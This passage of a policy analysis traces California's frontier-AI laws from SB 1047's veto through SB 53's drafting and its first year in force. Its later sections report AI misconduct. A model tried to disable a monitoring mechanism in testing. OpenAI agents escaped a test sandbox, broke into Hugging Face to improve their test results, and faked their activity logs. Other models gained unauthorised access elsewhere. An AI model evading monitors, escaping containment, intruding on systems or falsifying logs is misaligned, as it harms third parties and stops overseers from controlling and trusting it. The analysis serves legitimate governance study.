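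Wiener also said that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, so it was "patently absurd" to imply that it lacked an empirical basis. Their expertise does not settle the point, because no model had yet reached the bill's threshold and the tests for dangerous capabilities were immature. But Newsom's standard was also unclear, because he did not say how much evidence would justify a law.

The sponsors stressed the risk of delay. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action saw it as proof of the industry's influence. Wiener worried mainly that companies now faced no binding restrictions and that voluntary promises were unenforceable.

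The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

### The experts Newsom appointed

Newsom turned to three academics and policy experts for advice on what to do next: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Supporters of SB 1047 distrusted the choice of Li, who had campaigned against the bill and whose AI start-up had backing from Andreessen Horowitz, according to an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

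The wider group was more balanced. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. The draft's reviewers, who did not necessarily agree with it, included Ion Stoica, who had also signed the letter, and Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had urged state leaders to support the bill.

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025, and *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) invited comments. The group received more than 60, mostly from academics, businesses and non-profits, and published the final version on 17 June. It took no position on any particular bill.

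Bommasani and colleagues found partial evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, and did not produce the single forecast that Newsom seemed to call for in his message. But they did not think a state had to wait for harm to occur before acting, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. Simulations, tests and the history of other industries could also count as evidence.

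The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that the risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also cited new evidence that models could often detect when they were being tested.

### What the group recommended

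| Measure | Main advice | Reason to think it practicable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make developers disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing and effects after release | Companies already produce much of the information for their own use | Trade secrets, security and limits on compelled speech |
| Third-party assessment | Protect independent researchers who test models in the public interest | Outside cybersecurity testers have similar protections | Few agreed standards, and limited access to models |
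| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risky conduct even if it breaks no law | Other sectors and the EU already have such protections | Covering contractors costs more |
| Incident reporting | Require reports from developers and accept them from users, starting with a narrow set of harms | Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have such systems | Under-reporting, and the cost of investigating reports |

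There was good evidence that companies disclosed too little. An index published in 2024 scored 14 major developers on their openness. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how they reduced those risks and 15 percent for their models' effects after release. But these scores do not measure the cost of disclosing more. The group argued that companies could disclose more at "minimal, if any, cost" to their other interests, because they already had most of the information and could give the sensitive parts to the government in confidence. This is plausible for a safety plan or test report that already exists, but the group did not measure the cost.

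Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that developers of open-weight models may be unable to track what happens after release. They suggested collecting data from the companies that distribute or run the models, such as the number of downloads, queries or users. This would spare developers the monitoring that SB 1047's March draft had required. The data would show how widely people used a model, but often not what they used it for.

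Incident reporting seemed inexpensive for companies, which would pay only when something went wrong, but it might cost the government much more. The group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports. The group still expected the benefits to exceed the costs, but warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

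The group also drew broader evidence from history. Seat belts had saved thousands of lives a year without making American cars unaffordable, and building codes had not stopped people from building homes. The tobacco and oil industries had hidden what their own research showed. The car and building examples are good evidence that safety rules and a thriving industry can coexist, but they are weaker evidence about AI because car makers and builders had long experience of what fails. Some commenters also objected that the group had mostly chosen regulatory successes.

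### Thresholds after Newsom's criticism

Bommasani and colleagues agreed with part of Newsom's complaint about size. They concluded that lawmakers should not decide which models to regulate based only on the computing power used to train them. That measure predicts risk poorly because it does not reflect how companies distribute a model or how people use it. Developers were also getting better results from less training, partly by using more computing power when a model answers a question.

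The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not recommend abandoning thresholds based on computing power. It suggested that they might work best as a cheap first filter to find developers that deserved closer attention. SB 1047 would have worked partly this way. Its threshold determined which developers had to assess their models, and the level of risk then determined whether they could release them. But the bill also required audits and a shutdown capability for every covered model, however low the assessed risk.

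Test results and effects on the public are closer than computing power to what lawmakers care about, but a developer learns a model's test results only after building it and its effects only after releasing it. A law that used either as its threshold could not easily impose duties before training, such as SB 1047's duties on cybersecurity and shutdown. A developer can estimate computing power before training, and outsiders who run data centres may be able to check it.

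The group advised against using ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. A small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace whatever measure they chose as the technology changed, not just adjust its cutoff. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold but not replace it with a different test.

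### Shutdown, modified copies and liability

The group gave little guidance on the most disputed duties in SB 1047. It made no recommendation on whether to require developers to be able to shut down their models. It cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5 percent of the time after researchers led it to expect a shutdown. The group used such results to argue for oversight of how companies test and use models internally, though it did not think the results showed an immediate risk.

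In a footnote, the group suggested that policymakers might want different obligations for a model's original developer and for someone who later modifies it. It considered this distinction essential to proportionate regulation but did not propose where to draw the line.

The report also did not propose a standard of liability. It pointed out that courts would apply existing law to AI even if legislators did nothing, and argued that companies with good, independently verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits. This left the legislature free to require disclosure without defining reasonable care, as it largely did in SB 53.

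## How SB 53 changed each disputed duty

SB 53 dealt with the same dangers as SB 1047 and used the same computing threshold, but it mostly required companies to disclose their precautions rather than meet a standard of care. Legislators settled on this approach late. They amended the bill four times between 8 July and 5 September 2025, first adding duties and then removing many of them.

### From whistleblower bill to disclosure law

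Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. By February the bill largely protected AI company employees who reported dangers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, but it did not yet cover testing, shutdown or audits, so the vote is not evidence of senators' views on them.

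On 8 July, three weeks after the governor's working group published its final report, Wiener rewrote the bill. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a "safety and security protocol", publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The new text did not make developers liable for harm their models caused, which Wiener pointed out on social media, according to MultiState.

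The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis for its 16 July hearing, explains the amendments that Wiener accepted. Developers would have to state which capabilities they considered dangerous and what they would do if a model reached them. They would also have to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled, though they would not need to have that ability. The committee also added annual audits, but limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested.

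Most of the cuts came in September. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis with that title, dated 11 September, lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed protections for contractors who reported dangers. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, instead of publishing the assessments as the July text had required.

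A few changes made the bill stricter. The July text required a company to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. A later analysis from the California Legislature adds the words "comply with", which made it clearer that violating the protocol would break the law. In July the committee also gave companies 30 days to correct minor violations before facing a penalty, but the signed law has no such grace period.

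### Seven weeks with an audit requirement

SB 53 contained an audit requirement from 17 July to 2 September 2025. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that one version added the requirement and the next dropped it, and LegiScan gives the dates of the amendments. The requirement was removed after the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 1 on 29 August to approve the bill with amendments.

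From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The privacy committee compared letting companies assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there were few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards for them, so it gave the profession about four years to develop.

SB 53's auditors would also have had an easier task than SB 1047's. They would have checked whether a company had substantially followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, without having to judge reasonable care or know which safety tests are best. Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 objection that an auditor would not know what counted as passing would have been much weaker against SB 53.

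### What companies and trade groups said

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing in a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. The company preferred disclosure to "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and feared that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic also mentioned the confidential summaries of internal risks, which were added to the bill on 5 September, so it was endorsing a version that no longer required audits.

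In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they joined certain other safety regimes. It cited the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. PYMNTS quotes OpenAI as saying that the European code, which the company had just announced it would sign, "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A company making this argument can object to duplication, but it can hardly claim that the duties are impossible to meet.

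The final law grants a small part of OpenAI's request, for incident reporting only. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the reports, may designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then follow those instead. European rules do not qualify.

The committee's September analysis does not list Meta, Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI as registered supporters or opponents of SB 53, although the first two were among SB 1047's most prominent opponents. Their absence does not show that they accepted the bill, since companies can also lobby privately or through trade associations.

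Several trade associations did register opposition. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They objected that:

- the revenue test left out small companies with dangerous models;
- the bill did not state that a developer's duties ended once an unrelated party had substantially modified its model;
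- reports on internal risks might fall into the hands of criminals or foreign governments;
- a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error;
- a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.

The last two complaints are weak. The penalty must depend on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is the maximum. An incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the company can amend it later. The complaint about small companies is stronger, because it matches the working group's advice.

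Chamber of Progress wanted the opposite change. In a letter published in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it worried about the burden on start-ups and claimed that the bill required "an impractical level of detailed planning" for every conceivable misuse. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. SB 1047 had such a threshold, but SB 53's $100 million figure was for annual revenue, and legislators had already raised it by the time the analysis was published.

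### The duties compared

The details of SB 53 in this table come from AGORA's copy of the signed law. Accounts of its penalties vary, partly because the amount changed during the summer.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm | Large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk, follow that description, and publish summaries of the results |
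| Unsafe release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but large developers must follow any limits in their own framework |
| Derivatives | Reasonable care over modified copies | No duty of care |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
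| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose group had revenue above $500 million |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, after harm or an imminent threat; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only, with no need to show harm |

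SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's maximum first penalty would have been $20 million for a model whose computing power cost $200 million. But under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaks its own plan, even if no harm has occurred.

The penalty clause does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold. A small developer that hid a fatal incident would break the law without facing a civil penalty under that clause.

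The law still partly covers modified copies. Under its definitions, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. A large developer that publishes weights therefore has to explain how it assesses the danger from altered copies, but it does not have to reduce that danger to any particular level. It might also have to report a disaster that such a copy caused, because the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models. The reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and the law does not require it to monitor other people's computers.

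Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

### A safety plan that the company writes for itself

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, summarised SB 53's method in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Companies would define their own safety protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". Under the signed law, a large developer has to do the following:

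1. It writes a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the capabilities it considers dangerous, the safeguards it will use, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights.
2. It publishes the framework, leaving out trade secrets and information that could endanger security.
3. It complies with the framework and, when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarises its risk assessments.
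4. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Attorney General can sue if a company fails to publish a required document, violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about that framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

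This largely answers the objection, made by Meta, Lofgren and Ramaswamy in 2024, that a law could not hold companies to standards that did not exist. Suppose a company's framework promises to run a simulated cyberattack 300 times before each release and to add safeguards if the model ever succeeds. If the company runs the test only 50 times, a court can find a violation by comparing the promise with the company's records, without deciding whether 300 runs are enough or whether the simulation is realistic.

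However, the law sets almost no minimum for what a developer's plan must achieve. A company could promise only to "consider cyber risks using methods it finds suitable". Such a promise would be hard to break, so a company that makes precise commitments takes a greater legal risk than one that stays vague. The July text would have limited this problem by requiring companies to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but legislators dropped those words in September. According to the privacy committee, a developer only has to explain "whether and how" it deals with catastrophic risk.

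Companies can also change their plans. A developer whose new model failed one of its tests could rewrite the test, explain why and release the model. No official has to approve the change, and the law does not define a good justification. Because the company has 30 days to publish its explanation, the public might not learn of the change until after the release.

Other pressures may still push companies towards stronger plans. Researchers, customers and journalists can compare published frameworks. Each framework must also address how the company incorporates national and international standards, which will make those standards harder to ignore as they develop. Negligence law still applies too, because SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. If a model caused a disaster, a victim's lawyer could cite a weak framework as evidence of carelessness. The Legislature says in SB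 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not make due care a duty.

In July 2024, Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish enforceable safety plans and increasing a company's liability after a catastrophe if its plan was poor. Legislators adopted only the first idea in SB 53.

### Whether someone who fine-tunes a large model is covered

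Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and spends a few dollars fine-tuning it. The altered model still counts as a frontier model, because SB 53 adds the computing power used in the original training to that used in later modifications. This doesn't settle whether the hobbyist becomes a "frontier developer".

On the better reading, the hobbyist is not a frontier developer. The term covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the original company used nearly all of that power. The words "the person has used" would mean almost nothing if the hobbyist inherited the company's total, though one could argue that he does because the threshold includes the original run.

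The July text was riskier for companies that adapt other people's models. It covered a person who had trained a model "using" more than 10^26 operations, and it counted the original training run towards that total without specifying who had to have used the computing power. A company with revenue above $100 million might therefore have become a large developer by lightly fine-tuning a downloaded model. The September wording removed most of that risk.

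It also created a small gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2×10^25. The model's training now totals 1.1×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier developer. A single company that did both rounds of training would be covered.

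SB 1047's rule on large-scale fine-tuning would not have closed this gap either, because the starting model was below the threshold and the further training used fewer than the 3×10^25 operations the rule required.

From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, considering whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them. Only the legislature can make the changes, whereas the July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation.

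### Four narrow kinds of incident

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the one the privacy committee approved in July.

| Event | July text | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them | Report it | Report it only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Report it | Report it |
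| The developer loses control of a model | Report it if it causes death, injury or property loss | Report it only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Report it | Report it only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Report it | No duty to report it |

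SB 1047 would have required a company to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 requires a report only once somebody is hurt, when the warning may come too late. A model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone would also fall outside SB 53's first three categories of reportable incidents.

Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs. It covers deception aimed at the developer, not at users or other companies. Tests "designed to elicit this behavior" are exempt, but a developer might have to report deception that arises unexpectedly in another test, such as when a model being tested for hacking skills deceives the monitoring system.

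The 24-hour rule applies only when an event already fits one of the four categories of "critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model would not by itself trigger the rule, even if the company learned that terrorists had stolen it and planned to use it the next day. The privacy committee's example of an urgent report was a developer's discovery that its model had helped to create a biological weapon. Under the final definition, that discovery would probably not count until the weapon had caused harm.

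Some summaries make the duty sound broader than it is. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes an incident as behaviour that "results in or materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control. Under the statute, a risk without harm counts as an incident only in the deception category.

The narrow wording removes one of CalChamber's objections to SB 1047's March 2024 draft, that a developer would have to watch for incidents on every computer running its model. Companies will rarely have to investigate minor events or decide whether they count as incidents. But dropping the report about danger thresholds did little to make reporting more feasible, because a company that sets a threshold and tests for it already knows when a model has reached it.

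### Why the bill became narrower

Legislators may have narrowed the bill because they accepted that SB 1047's duties were unworkable, because they were following the working group, or because they needed votes and the governor's signature.

The working group's influence is clearest in the July rewrite. The bill's sponsors matched its main parts to four of the group's recommendations: published safety plans, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill also left out a shutdown duty and a standard of liability, neither of which the group's report had recommended.

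The group's advice does not explain the September cuts. The group had called for third-party assessment, but legislators removed audits. They also raised the revenue threshold to five times its July level, although the group had warned against ordinary measures of company size. MultiState had earlier expressed surprise at how closely the principles in the group's draft echoed SB 1047, which also suggests that the report did not require so light a law.

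Concerns about feasibility clearly influenced the committee in July. It exempted open-weight models from the shutdown disclosure because their developers cannot stop downloaded copies, and it delayed audits because the auditing profession was immature. Since those changes had already addressed the concerns, feasibility does not explain why legislators then deleted both provisions. For example, a company that hosts its own model can easily disclose whether it can turn the model off. Feasibility also does not explain why legislators cut the maximum penalty by 90% or stopped protecting contractors.

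The committee's phrase "to address opposition concerns" is the most direct evidence of why the bill changed in September, and it suggests bargaining. Legislators probably did not need all those concessions to pass the bill. The Assembly had comfortably passed the far more demanding SB 1047, and the privacy committee voted 9 to 0 for a version of SB 53 that included audits. Newsom's signature was the greater obstacle after his 2024 veto of SB 1047.

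Only circumstantial evidence suggests that Newsom required particular cuts. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" and its support for innovation. That shows he was willing to sign this bill, but not whether he would have rejected one with audits or a higher penalty. The September committee analysis mentions no demand from him.

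The best explanation is therefore that SB 53 became a disclosure law because of the working group, and that legislators weakened it after July because they were bargaining with opponents. SB 53's narrower scope is poor evidence that legislators had come to see all of SB 1047's duties as unworkable, because they dropped the shutdown duty even for models on a developer's own servers, where companies could have met it.

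## What compliance with SB 53 has shown

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so there is now some evidence of how the law works in practice. Its publication duties added little to what the leading companies already did. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, although some gave too little information. A company can also include its transparency report in a system card, which the leading developers were already producing. For example, the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, describes the safeguards OpenAI applied.

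It is harder to tell whether companies follow what they publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outsiders can read companies' frameworks and system cards, but the reports they send the state about incidents and internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, without naming companies.

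Even the state may learn little about internal risks. SB 53 requires a company to send summaries of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its own models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warned in a July legal commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that such a reporting duty rewards companies for assessing less unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer to describe how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description, but the company decides how demanding the description is.

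### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At the release, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but as a precaution it monitored use automatically and limited access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

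Those measures were mainly meant to stop people misusing the model. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by a high-risk model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that the company had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

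OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

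The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have corrected any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

A court would find this harder to settle than a dispute over whether a company had run a promised number of tests. It would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it might then have to decide whether indirect tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy, which would raise the same problem of immature testing that critics had complained about in SB 1047. But OpenAI chose this condition and its wording itself, so it could have avoided much of the difficulty by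 writing a clearer rule.

It could also have changed the framework openly and published its reasons. The law does not settle whether a clarification in a system card counts as a material change.

The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and revise it. If the allegation is right, OpenAI failed to meet a very easy requirement. Even if it is wrong, the dispute shows that outsiders can struggle to tell what a published framework requires.

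### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

SB 53 gave the state no way to prevent this. The law holds a company to its published frontier AI framework, which may differ from an older voluntary policy. If the pledge was outside Anthropic's framework, SB 53 never made it binding, and if it was inside, Anthropic could remove it by publishing the new text and a justification.

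Other companies have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The finding covers only these promises and doesn't compare how well the companies' frameworks work.

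OpenAI paused an unreleased model in July after the model escaped its test environment and posted material on the software-sharing site GitHub, so the changes do not show that pausing is technically difficult. But competitors keep working during a long pause, which makes a voluntary pledge hardest to keep when the race is close. Anthropic's decision suggests that a disclosure law leaves in place much of the competitive temptation the company warned of when it supported SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned every covered developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company that held back a dangerous model would have had less reason to fear that a rival could lawfully release one.

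### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to improve their test results. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

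Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that none of these applied. The fourth concerns deception, and has three conditions:

- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A report that METR published in late August found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes this condition easier to meet.
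- **The deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it.** OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so this condition was probably met. KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation reads the exemption too broadly.
- **The deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries. Against that, the condition concerns risk and does not require actual harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could do enough damage.

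The law therefore arguably required a report, but the state disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. No court has considered whether the law required a report in this case.

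SB 1047's definition was broader. It covered an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm in one of four ways, and it did not require injury or deception. Two of the four fit the intrusion well: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. If OpenAI's models were above the bill's thresholds, as leading models in 2026 presumably were, the company would probably have had to report the intrusion. It could have argued that the intrusion only revealed an existing danger rather than increasing it, but relying on that argument would have been risky. Wiener also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

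The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably also have required a report, because it lacked the condition about catastrophic risk. The concessions legislators made to opponents in September 2025 may therefore have determined whether OpenAI had to report to the state.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, dates its discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. Counting from that date gives these deadlines:

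| Text | Was a report required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Probably | 23 July, or earlier if OpenAI already had enough facts to suspect an incident |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Probably | 4 August |
| SB 53 as signed | Arguably, but the state says no | 4 August, if at all |

OpenAI could have met the strictest of these deadlines, since it told the public on 21 July. A company may well need longer than 72 hours to understand an incident, but a first notice can be short. Under SB 1047, it would have been harder to determine when the 72 hours began. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the state might have argued that a report on those earlier events was due well before July.

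No report to the state under SB 53 has become public, but such reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

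### What a broader reporting rule would involve

Arnold and Llerena argued that incident reporting should not depend on proving deception or loss of control, because officials often need a report before they can tell whether either occurred. Experts also disagree about the terms. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the July incident a loss of human control. She thought people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task the models had been told to do.

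Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure. They suggested that a company send a brief notice first if writing a full report would distract it from containing the problem, and that it report less urgent events periodically.

A broader rule would not necessarily burden companies much. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI counted more than 80 occasions in testing when agents escaped its control. SB 53's reporting form is short, so 80 reports would be a small task for a company of OpenAI's size, especially one that had already counted the events. The state would have the harder job of deciding which events mattered. The rule would be harder for an open-weight developer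 to follow if it extended to copies on other people's computers, as CalChamber objected in 2024.

### The state's lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta considered the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous.

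Press accounts describe two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and mention no separate claim under SB 53. The state could perhaps still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 also requires a company to explain in its framework how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. OpenAI could therefore have violated its framework in July even if it had no duty to report the incident.

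The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. For a developer's violation of its safety or reporting duties, SB 53 provides only a civil penalty. In this case the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalties it seeks are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

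80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The real figure could be much higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

The nuisance claim also revives the 2024 argument over whether developers already faced liability under existing law. The state contends that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court would weigh risks against benefits, much as it would when judging reasonable care, but without SB 1047's list of considerations. Legislators left a standard of care out of SB 53, yet OpenAI may still have to defend its safeguards in court. If the claim succeeds, it will support Wiener's position that developers were already exposed to liability, and removing the standard will have spared companies less uncertainty than they hoped.

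OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had made an extensive effort to understand and address it since July. Showing that other laboratories had the same problem would not be a complete defence in a negligence case, as the tugboat owners found in 1932. The court has not yet ruled on either of the state's claims.

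### Calls for stricter rules

In August 2026, about a month after the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026; The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The Next Web's title is misleading because the bill OpenAI had fought was SB 1047.

The proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would also require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not evade the company's internal controls. Because these duties would require precautions, they are closer to SB 1047's cybersecurity requirements than to SB 53's disclosure rules.

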